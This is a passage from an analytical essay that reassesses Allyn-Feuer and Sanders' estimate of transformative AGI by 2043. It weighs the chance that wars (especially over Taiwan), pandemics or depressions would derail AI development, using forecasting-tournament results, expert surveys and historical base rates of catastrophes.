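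Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the growth might come too late to help. Cheap AGI would transform the economy, but developers would first have to build, without its help, the chips and power plants it needed. The critic agreed in part, but expected useful AI to be speeding up research and attracting investment long before then. Both arguments have merit, but the choice between them has little effect on the combined risk. Using one in ten instead of one in two would lower the risk of derailment by depression from 5% to 1%, and the combined risk from 40% to 38%.

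### Order in time and order in logic

The critic who raised the Taiwan problem also asked when the derailments were supposed to happen. The table lists them after the five technical steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave those steps only about a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, so if developers do complete them by then, they probably do so only shortly before the deadline. That would leave perhaps a year or two in which a war could derail development, and a 30% risk would be far too high for so short a period.

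Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that the order of the steps was logical, not chronological. The technical steps give the chance that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043 if nothing derailed it. The remaining steps give the chance that nothing derails it from 2023 onwards. A pandemic in 2025 could therefore count as a derailment, even though nobody would have completed the technical steps by then.

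That makes the multiplication valid, but some of the inputs become harder to justify. As the critic noted, the paper's risk estimates, such as the one for a man-made pandemic, often assume that AGI already exists. AGI did not exist in 2025, so it could not have helped anyone create a pandemic that year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they expected expensive AGI to exist for quite some time before the cheap, transformative kind. This justifies a higher risk in the later years, but applying that higher risk to all twenty years would overstate the total.

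The same reasoning helps defend the 75% share for war. If AI would arrive only just before 2043 even in the successful futures, a delay of a year or two would be enough to push it past that date, and a severe war would usually cause a delay that long. But this defence works only for people who share the paper's pessimism about technology. Someone who expects AI by 2032 should think far fewer wars would delay it past 2043.

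### Shocks that speed AI up

The ten steps allow for extreme events that slow AI but not for extreme events that speed it up. The critic proposed adding "rerailments", events that would bring AI by 2043 when it would otherwise have come later. Governments might race one another to build it, as they once raced to build nuclear weapons. An AI system that was brilliant but too expensive for ordinary work might make the scientific discoveries needed for a cheap one, or very rapid economic growth might greatly increase investment in the industry.

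He gave each of these a 5% chance, purely as an illustration. The chance of at least one is then 14%. Since this applies to the 99% of futures in which AI was not on course, it raises the overall probability of transformative AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to about 14%. Even a 1% chance for each would raise it to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they had not explicitly allowed for such events and said that doing so would be very reasonable.

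The effect is so large only because their starting figure was so small. If AI is likely to arrive by 2043 anyway, there are few futures in which it would otherwise be late and a disruption could speed it up, so derailments matter more than rerailments. Still, the same disruption could either delay AI or hasten it. Another critic, asked about an invasion of Taiwan, guessed that there was a 20% chance it would make transformative AI by 2043 more likely. He thought the chance was higher for a war that began by 2030, which would leave time for a government programme to produce results, and close to zero for one that began in 2041. The paper includes a step for the chance that such a war derails AI but none for the chance that it speeds AI up, so its 30% is a gross figure.

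### What has happened to the AI forecasts since 2023

Most of the paper's technical evidence comes from an earlier period. The paper discusses the limits of GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that GPT-4 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the equivalent task length for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure.

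Revenue from AI has grown as well. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $4 billion a quarter. In the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, it was $89 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in 2023. By the end of July 2026, its sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

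The least likely of the ten steps was a fall in running costs to $25 an hour. The paper put the cost of running a human-level AGI in 2023 at about $1 million an hour, so it would have to fall 40,000-fold. A critic objected at the time that computers already matched people at some visual tasks with millions of times less computing power than the paper's view of the brain seemed to require. Nobody has built a system that meets the paper's definition, so the estimate has never been tested directly. But companies now sell AI that does hours of a programmer's work at prices ordinary businesses pay, which is hard to reconcile with a cost near $1 million an hour.

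The paper also cited self-driving cars as a warning that AI learns slowly in the physical world. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities, although the technology took much longer than car companies promised.

Forecasters now expect transformative AI far sooner than the paper predicted. Even the cautious experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave answers that imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of that date.

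None of these milestones requires robots that can do nearly all physical work, or enough chips to replace most workers, so the 2043 forecast could still be correct. Sanders also argued that partial automation would speed up AI research only modestly. If AI did half the work of OpenAI's staff of about 400, he reasoned, they would achieve as much as 800 people, which would be useful but not revolutionary, and they would still have to wait for computing power for their experiments.

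Evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers is mixed. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI was making programmers about twice as fast. His evidence ranged from a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times to an internal Anthropic survey with an average of four times. METR thought its own figure was too low because AI enthusiasts were less likely to take part. A doubling is about what Sanders described. But Kokotajlo expects the gain to keep growing exponentially, in which case it would not stay modest for long.

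### The same risks over six years

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers who thought AI was only five to ten years away to reduce the derailment figures. If the risk is the same every year, a 60% chance of avoiding derailment over twenty years means a yearly risk of about 2.5%. Over six years the chance of avoiding it is 0.6^(6/20), or 86%, so the risk of derailment falls from 40% to 14%. War contributes about 10 percentage points of the 14%, pandemics 3 and depressions 1.5. The total risk is 12% over five years and 23% over ten.

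A yearly risk of 2.5% is still high, five times the 0.5% used earlier to illustrate the race between AI and a disruption that halts its development. If the median date for AI's arrival is six years away, the race formula gives an 18% chance that the disruption comes first. If the median is twenty-four years away, the chance is 47%.

But the 14% still relies on the paper's assumption that three in four severe wars would make AI miss its deadline. If AI is due in 2032 and the deadline is still 2043, a war would have to delay AI by more than a decade to do that. If only one severe war in four did so, the risk of derailment by war over six years would be under 4%, and the combined risk would be about 8%, even with the pandemic and depression figures unchanged. The 14% is better understood as the chance of a disruption that delays AI by at least a year or two.

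Other considerations raise the estimate. A short window gives companies less time to build chip factories outside Taiwan, so the strongest criticism of the war estimate applies much less. The risk of war may also be concentrated in the next few years rather than spread evenly over twenty. If half of the accumulated risk from all three disruptions fell within the first six years, the chance of derailment in that time would be 23% instead of 14%. Whether the risk is concentrated this way depends mainly on Taiwan, for which forecasters have produced newer estimates than the 2023 figures used here.

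## What forecasting panels and prediction markets expect

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on their own judgement about war. Larger groups have also forecast wars and pandemics. Their forecasts help in estimating the chance of war, but are little help in estimating how a war would affect AI.

### War over Taiwan and world war

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 (Williams, Karger et al., *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024). That is about 5% a year, twice the yearly rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for severe wars of every kind.

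Two of those years have passed without an invasion. If the risk was the same each year, the chance of one by 2030 is now about 17%. The chance of an invasion that halts frontier AI development for years is then about 4% if one invasion in four would do so, and about 13% if three in four would.

The 25% estimate deserves some caution because the institute chose these people for their knowledge of nuclear weapons, not Chinese military planning, and very few of them came from East Asia. They also forecast only the years to 2030, so their answers don't support extending a rate of 5% a year over twenty-four years, which would make an invasion 71% likely.

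In autumn 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank on international affairs, surveyed around 450 geopolitics experts from 72 countries, according to Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that 40% foresee another world war. IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* gives the exact figures, with 41.2% saying one will happen within ten years and 58.8% saying it will not. Of those who said yes, 43% thought the war would start around Taiwan, 25% in Eastern Europe and 13% in the Middle East. Nearly half of the respondents were American.

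The previous year's survey, in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), also found that 40% of respondents expected a world war. Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts* (2025) describes such a war as a multifront conflict among great powers.

The roughly 40% in these results is the share of respondents who answered yes, not the probability of a world war. Respondents might all have answered no if they each thought the chance was 45%, or all answered yes if they each thought it was 55%. Treating the 41.2% as a probability would imply a yearly risk of about 5% and a 72% chance of world war within twenty-four years, which the respondents never claimed. The surveys do show that a large minority of specialists consider a world war more likely than not, and that many of them have Taiwan in mind.

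### Nuclear war

The largest set of forecasts on global catastrophes comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally saw other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the institute paid for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

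The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at today's population. The 2024 survey used a threshold of 10 million deaths.

| Event involving nuclear weapons | Deadline | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single use kills more than 1,000 people (2022) | End of 2030 | 4% | 4.5% |
| At least 10 million deaths (2024) | Before 2045 | 1% | 5% |
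| More than 10% of humanity dies (2022) | End of 2050 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies (2022) | End of 2100 | 4% | 8% |

The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. The 2022 group thought a disaster killing 800 million people by 2050 was more likely than the 2024 group thought one killing 10 million by 2045, and the extra five years cannot explain the difference. The groups had different members, and the 2022 tournament began only a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have affected the answers. A difference of one percentage point between panels therefore means little. The 2022 samples of specialists were also small, with thirteen nuclear experts answering the catastrophe question and only four answering the question about a single use of a nuclear weapon.

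The experts' 5% is about 0.25% a year, or 1.5% over six years and 6% over twenty-four. The superforecasters' 1% gives 0.3% over six years and 1.2% over twenty-four. Even the experts' rate is just below the bottom of Hellman's range for a full-scale nuclear war, although the experts' estimate also includes smaller wars.

Some of those smaller wars would probably not halt AI development. Williams and colleagues found that participants spread the risk fairly evenly across Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill 10 million people without damaging a chip factory in Taiwan or a data centre in the United States, although the effects on trade and climate might still be severe.

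The nuclear risk overlaps with the risk of an invasion of Taiwan. The median expert thought an invasion would roughly double the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. With a 25% chance of invasion, the chance of both is 2.5%, so about half of the nuclear risk comes from futures in which China invades. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions, but adding the two risks together would count many of the same futures twice. The 10% estimate also means that nine in ten invasions would not lead to 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045, so most of the danger to AI from an invasion would come from the conventional war.

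### Pandemics

Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) cites an estimate that COVID-19 killed about 10 million people in 2021, or 0.1% of the world's population. The paper also reports tournament forecasts for deadlier pandemics, the smallest of which would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would cause a pandemic this deadly by 2050, and a 1.7% chance that any other pathogen would. The fourteen biosecurity experts gave 8% and 5%. If the two kinds of pandemic are independent, the chance of at least one is about 3% by the superforecasters' forecasts and 13% by the experts'.

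Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives forecasts of the chance that a pandemic will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. For engineered pathogens, superforecasters put it at 0.85% and experts at 4%. For natural pathogens, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' 0.85%, an exception to the usual pattern of experts giving the higher forecast.

AI may be raising this risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These rates amount to 2% and 9% over six years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks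 from LLMs*, AI systems already had some of these abilities, which the participants had not expected before 2030. The experts also thought that safeguards, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the risk back down to almost 0.3%.

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be far smaller than COVID-19, which did not halt AI development, so only a small part of the 1.5% could count as the risk of a disruption that would halt it.

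### A yearly rate for all catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a median 9% chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100, while experts gave 20%. For human extinction, the medians were 1% and 6%.

Clancy used these totals to estimate the chance each year that the trends of the past century will remain a useful guide to the future. He was studying whether faster science does more good than harm, and he wanted to give less weight to benefits that would come after the world had changed beyond recognition.

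He first removed engineered pandemics, which his model handled separately. That left an 8.26% chance of catastrophe for superforecasters and 16.67% for experts. He then added the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, which he treated as a sign of transformative AI. The superforecasters put this at 2.75% and the AI experts at 25%, so the totals were 11.01% and 41.67%. Spreading them evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 gives the yearly chance of staying on course:

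Superforecasters: (1 − 0.1101)^(1/77) = 99.85%

Experts: (1 − 0.4167)^(1/77) = 99.3%

The chance of leaving the present course is therefore 0.15% a year for superforecasters and 0.7% for experts. These figures count the arrival of transformative AI as one way of leaving, so they don't measure disruption alone. AI-driven growth makes up a quarter of the superforecasters' total and three-fifths of the experts'. The table compares Clancy's figures with a simpler calculation, which leaves out economic growth, adds engineered pandemics back in, and spreads the 9% and 20% over the same 77 years.

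| | Yearly chance | Within 6 years | Within 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the present course, superforecasters | 0.15% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Leaving the present course, experts | 0.7% | 4% | 15.5% |
| Any catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.12% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Any catastrophe, experts | 0.29% | 1.7% | 7% |

Removing AI-driven growth cuts the experts' twenty-four-year figure by more than half. Even the lower figures are somewhat too high for this purpose, because they include catastrophes caused by AI, many of which could happen only after developers had built very advanced systems. The experts and superforecasters also differed most about AI and least about nuclear war, so they probably disagree less about the disasters that could come before transformative AI than their totals suggest.

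Clancy doubted that a disaster killing 10% of humanity would permanently change the direction of civilisation. When he counted only extinction and AI-driven growth, the yearly chance of staying on course rose to 99.95% based on superforecasters' forecasts and 99.54% based on experts'.

### Why the forecasters disagree

Forecasters of nuclear war have very little history to work from. Some participants in the tournament used a base rate of zero, because nuclear weapons have never killed 10% of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one team wrote that the choice of base rate could change the forecast by a factor of ten or more. The teams also disagreed about whether the war in Ukraine and US-China tensions made the period unusually dangerous, or whether people who thought so were overweighting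 recent news.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Whether one occurred would greatly affect the number of deaths but matter less for AI over the next few decades, because a war that destroyed the main cities of the United States and China would stop frontier development for years whether or not crops failed in Africa.

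The experts may also have been unusually worried people. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with global catastrophes. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19%), so those who stayed may not be typical of their fields. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, although these dangers have little in common. This suggests that each forecast partly reflects how dangerous the person thinks the world is in general.

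Members of the public gave higher figures than either group, including a 10% chance of 10 million nuclear deaths before 2045. These figures are weak evidence, because the public's estimates of the chance of extinction fell about a millionfold when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of percentages, as readers of its announcement pointed out.

### Whose record is better

Superforecasters earned the name by predicting events up to about two years ahead, and nobody has a comparable record for predictions decades ahead. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On those questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than the public.

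Neither group did better than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the extended trend. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, and a method that assumes no change scores well on such questions until an event like a war occurs.

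The results so far are a weak test of the disaster forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and the experts gave 2%. No such attack happened, but that would also have been the likely outcome if the true chance had been 10%. It is also hard to judge a 2005 survey in which 79 specialists in security and the spread of nuclear weapons gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, which is what those specialists had thought most likely.

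Accuracy on the short-term questions was also almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk, so it gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 9% to the experts' 20%. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers did tend to give lower estimates of risk. The institute is testing whether this skill predicts long-term accuracy, but it will take decades to find out.

The groups' records differ most clearly on AI. On four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI reached that level in July 2025. So even if the superforecasters are right about how often catastrophes happen, they have probably overestimated how much time there is for one to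 occur before transformative AI is developed.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, reward accuracy with money. This works poorly for rare disasters decades away. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is no nuclear catastrophe before 2045 costs 95 cents. A trader who is sure there will be none can earn only 5 cents after more than eighteen years. A savings account would probably pay more, so the trader has little reason to correct the price. A trader who bets on the catastrophe may not be able to collect if it happens. Market prices are more useful for events that could happen within a year or so.

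### From the chance of disaster to the chance of a halt

All these questions are about invasions, wars or deaths, not whether AI development would stop or for how long. Clancy comes closest when he considers pandemics deadly enough to end progress towards transformative AI. He derives a yearly risk of about 1 in 625,000 from the superforecasters' extinction forecasts in the tournament, and 1 in 4,375 from the experts'. Both risks begin in the late 2030s, when he assumes people could first engineer such a pathogen. Even if the experts' rate applied throughout the next twenty-four years, the total risk would be only about 0.5%. This estimate covers prevention by only one kind of disaster and excludes every disruption from which AI developers would eventually recover.

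The death toll of a disruption is also a poor guide to how much it would harm AI development. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories might kill far fewer than 10 million people and still halt frontier development for years, while a pandemic that killed 80 million might not. The experts put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at 5% a year, about seventeen times the chance they give a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. If even one invasion in ten would halt AI development, invasions would add more to the risk of a halt than those catastrophes, even if every one of those catastrophes did halt it.

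Forecasters could estimate that share directly. In their nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues asked how an invasion of Taiwan would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. They could ask the same people when they expect transformative AI if China invades by 2030 and if it does not. The difference between the two dates would be an estimate of the delay.

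## How often wars, pandemics and depressions have happened

Forecasters have almost no past nuclear wars to count, but they have two thousand years of records of other wars, epidemics and famines, and estimates of economic output in many countries going back to 1870.

### Disasters that killed at least 1% of humanity

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a base rate of about 2% a year. For events that kill 10%, he estimates 0.2% a year. His draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists the events.

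| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–1520 | 6 million | 1.3% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic in Mexico | 1545–1548 | 9 million | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine in India | 1630–1632 | 7 million | 1.4% |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 10 million | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine in India | 1783–1784 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| Skull famine in India | 1789–1793 | 11 million | 1.2% |
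| Famine in India, China, Brazil and northern Africa | 1876–1879 | 17 million | 1.2% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 22 million | 1.3% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 20 million | 1.1% |
| Influenza pandemic | 1918–1920 | 41 million | 2.2% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 million | 3.1% |

Most of these events would probably not have halted a research programme like today's. Six of the 11 were famines, which killed mainly poor people in the countryside and left the leading industrial countries of the time largely unharmed. For example, Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, as one of these famines was beginning. A famine that killed 80 million people in China today would do more damage to AI, because Chinese factories supply much of the world's electronics. But the last major famine ended in 1961, and farmers now produce far more food. The two Mexican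 epidemics did most of their damage within one region.

The 1918 influenza pandemic reached almost every country, but it came in waves of a few months each. A similar pandemic would probably slow AI companies rather than stop them. The two world wars are the clearest examples of disruptions that could halt AI development. They cut trade between the main industrial powers for years, and the second was fought across the part of East Asia where companies now make most advanced chips.

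If only the two world wars were severe enough to have halted AI development, they make up 18% of the 11 events, which is between the one in ten and one in four used in earlier examples. Two such wars since 1500 is a rate of 0.4% a year, which gives a 2% chance of at least one over six years and a 9% chance over twenty-four. Counting only from 1900 raises the rate to 1.6% a year and the chances to 9% and 32%.

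The later starting date is partly justified, because nobody could have fought an industrial world war in 1600. But it exaggerates the risk, because it starts the count just before both wars. Starting in 1815 gives about 1% a year, but this understates the risk by leaving out the Napoleonic Wars, which had just ended. The choice of starting date alone can change the estimate fourfold.

The 0.2% annual rate for events that kill 10% of humanity is an extrapolation, because no event since 1500 has come close to that size. Steinhardt noticed that, among events that killed at least 1%, frequency fell roughly in proportion as the share of deaths rose, so an event ten times as deadly would be about ten times as rare. A direct count gives only two events that killed 10% in about two thousand years, the Plague of Justinian in the 540s and the Black Death in the 1340s, which is a rate of 0.1% a year.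 Together, the two rates imply a chance of between 2% and 5% over twenty-four years.

The older records are also incomplete. Catastrophes appear to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines follow this pattern, so Steinhardt suspects that historians recorded a larger share of the catastrophes from those periods. He found no clear trend between 1500 and 1900.

Measuring deaths as a share of humanity creates a further problem for forecasts, because one per cent of the world's population is now more than 80 million people, and a war that killed as many people as the Second World War would no longer qualify. The criterion also excludes events that destroy wealth or trade without killing many people, such as the Great Depression.

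### Whether large wars have become rarer

No event since 1945 has killed 1% of humanity within a decade. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has declined over the centuries, and that the share of people who die in war has fallen too. He credited stronger states, trade and changing moral attitudes, among other causes. If he is right, a base rate calculated from a period that includes the world wars is too high for the present.

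His critics reply that the death tolls of wars have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few extreme wars account for most of the deaths. By contrast, the tallest person in a group of 100 hardly changes the group's average height. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted a curve to the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among wars that killed at least about 7,000 soldiers, the chance that a war kills x or more is proportional to x^(−0.53). Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare.

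Suppose there are 100 wars that each kill at least 10,000 soldiers. On Clauset's curve, about 30 of them kill at least 100,000, nine kill at least a million, and three kill at least 10 million. Even if every war kills only the minimum for its size group, the three largest account for 77% of the deaths. Someone who observes a random 30 of these wars has about a 34% chance of seeing none of the three largest. An observer who missed them would estimate the average death toll at less than a quarter of its true value, and might conclude that war had become much less dangerous.

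Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analyzed 565 conflicts since the first century. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously. There were none in the sixty years before the study, but if these conflicts arrive at random, any sixty-year period has a 52% chance of containing none. They estimated that the true average death toll is at least 1.6 times the average in the historical record, because the record is too short to include enough of the worst cases.

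They also objected to Pinker's method of scaling old wars up to today's population, which makes those wars look larger and the present more peaceful. With that scaling, the average gap between conflicts of 5 million deaths falls to 35 years and the chance of sixty years without one falls to 18%, which makes such a gap better evidence of a decline, though still weak.

Many of the ancient death tolls may be badly wrong. Historians often say that the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people, but they inferred this partly from a fall in the number of people in the tax census. Cirillo and Taleb point out that the rebellion may have killed tax collectors or driven them away, so the real toll could be a tenth of that. They still found that errors and omissions in the data made little difference to their estimate of how heavy the tail is.

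Clauset used a shorter and more reliable record to test whether the years after the Second World War were unusually peaceful. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, as a quarter of the wars in his record did. States began 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or about one every six years, but five between 1940 and 2003, or about one every thirteen years.

He then simulated many alternative histories. In each, wars started in the same years as the real ones, but their sizes were drawn at random from the full historical record, so the chance that a war would be large never changed. In 62% of these histories, at least one 64-year period had five or fewer large wars. A long peace like the one after 1945 is therefore quite normal, even if nothing has made large wars less likely. Clauset calculated that the pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years after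 2003 before it differed convincingly from chance. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, reaching that point would have taken only a few decades less.

If the danger has stayed constant, the chance of a war at least as deadly for soldiers as the Second World War is 43% per century. That is about 0.6% a year, or 3% over 6 years and 13% over 24.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller criticised the idea that war has declined on different grounds in *Only the Dead* (2019). A death rate per person measures how dangerous war is for the average person, so it falls whenever the population grows faster than the death toll, even if governments are just as willing to fight. Braumoeller instead examined how often states used force against states they could realistically have fought. This rate showed no steady decline, rising during the Cold War and falling afterwards. He also found no good evidence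 that wars, once started, had become less deadly.

These results don't prove that the danger is unchanged. With only 95 wars, and few large ones, Clauset's test could easily miss a real decline, and he accepts that a moderate one may have happened. A decline would also have plausible causes, including alliances, trade and the spread of democracy. If these have halved the danger, the chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War within twenty-four years would be about 7% instead of 13%, which is still too high to ignore.

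### Pandemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) covers epidemics since 1600. It measures each epidemic's intensity as its deaths divided by the world's population and by the number of years it lasted. The distribution of intensities has a heavy tail, so extreme epidemics are more likely than typical ones would suggest.

A study of epidemics over four centuries found that the number per year varied greatly, and that the estimated chance of one as intense as the 1918 influenza varied with it, between 0.27% and 1.9% a year. Its estimate for the present is about one every 400 years, or 0.25% a year. According to the study, extreme epidemics could become up to three times as likely in the coming decades, because environmental change is bringing people into contact with more animal diseases. A rate of 0.25% a year gives a 1.5% chance of an epidemic as intense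 as the 1918 influenza over six years and 6% over 24 years. Tripling the rate raises those chances to 4% and 17%.

Steinhardt's list supports the lower rate. It includes one epidemic since 1600, the influenza of 1918, or 0.23% a year. The superforecasters gave a 1.7% chance that a non-engineered pandemic will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050, which is about a quarter of what a rate of 0.25% a year implies. The biosecurity experts' 5% is much closer. Vaccines and antibiotics are a good reason to go below the historical rate, although air travel now spreads a new disease faster than ships did in 1918.

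### Economic collapses

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, looked for peak-to-trough falls of at least 10% in output or consumption per person in about three dozen countries. A country that was not already in such a crisis had about a 3.5% chance of entering one each year. The average crisis reduced output or consumption per person by a little over 20% and lasted about three and a half years.

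For a single country, a rate of 3.5% a year implies a 19% chance of at least one crisis over six years and a 57% chance over twenty-four. The crises were concentrated in the world wars and the Great Depression, when many countries had them at the same time. Adding this rate to a rate for wars would therefore count much of the same risk twice.

Some of the crises would also hardly affect AI. American output fell by more than a tenth after 1945 because factories stopped making weapons, and the country was not in a depression. Spain's output fell by about 11% in 2020, while AI companies elsewhere kept growing. A collapse in only one country would threaten frontier AI development mainly if that country were the United States, China or an important supplier of chips.

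A worldwide depression is more relevant but much rarer. The only clear peacetime case since 1870 was in the 1930s, which gives a rate of 0.64% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed 0.5%, which is consistent with the record. The record is less useful for checking their other assumption, that half of depressions would delay AI past 2043.

| Event | Record | Yearly rate | Within 6 years | Within 24 years |
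|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any event that kills 1% of humanity | Steinhardt, since 1500 | 2% | 11% | 38% |
| Any event that kills 10% of humanity | Steinhardt, by extrapolation | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| War with as many battle deaths as the Second World War | Clauset, 1823–2003 | 0.56% | 3% | 13% |
| Epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | Marani and colleagues, since 1600 | 0.25% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Worldwide depression in peacetime | One case since 1870 | 0.64% | 4% | 14% |
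| Fall of 10% in one country's output or consumption | Barro and Ursúa, since 1870 | 3.5% | 19% | 57% |

Estimating the rate of halting disruptions from these figures requires a guess about how many of the events would stop AI development for years. Suppose every war on the scale of the Second World War would stop it, as would one in four of the epidemics and worldwide depressions. The combined rate is then about 0.8% a year, which gives a 5% chance of a halting disruption over six years and 17% over twenty-four. With this rate, the race formula gives about a 6% chance that a halting disruption comes before transformative AI if the median arrival is six years away, and about 20% if it is twenty-four years away. The true rate could easily be half or double 0.8%, because the war figure relies mainly on two wars, the depression figure relies on a single case, and the one-in-four share is only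 a judgement.

### Whether the present rate is higher

In 2025, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 65 armed conflicts in which at least one side was a state, the most in any year since its records begin in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Eight were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record. Thirteen conflicts each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the highest number of such conflicts since 1992.

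Deaths have risen less steadily. The program's researchers counted almost 75,600 deaths from organised violence in 2019 (Pettersson and Öberg, *Organized violence, 1989–2019*, 2020). The figure reached 310,000 in 2022 and fell to 154,000 in 2023 (Davies, Engström and colleagues, *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*). It rose to 187,000 in 2024 and 244,600 in 2025 (OPB, *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, 2026).

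The increase has lasted several years. Rustad (2026) found in *Conflict Trends* that more people died in battle in the past five years than in the previous twenty combined. Since then, the United States and Iran have gone to war. Uppsala's provisional count for the first four months of 2026 was almost double the count for the same months of 2025, according to Lebanon24's *العالم أمام رقم مقلق.. 2025 عام الحروب الأكثر دموية منذ عقود*.

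Armed conflict is more common than it was in the 2010s, but almost all of it is far too small to halt AI development. It killed about 0.003% of humanity in 2025, roughly one three-hundredth of Steinhardt's threshold. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year, more than three times Clauset's minimum for a large war, yet AI companies made rapid progress throughout the war. One war of that size is also consistent with the long peace, which included a large war about every thirteen years.

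The greater danger is that one of the new conflicts between states will grow. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), Clauset, Walter and colleagues studied how battle deaths changed from year to year within wars between 1946 and 2008. A tenfold rise in deaths from one year to the next was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. This helps explain how the Second World War could kill 16.6 million soldiers when the median war between states killed 7,900.

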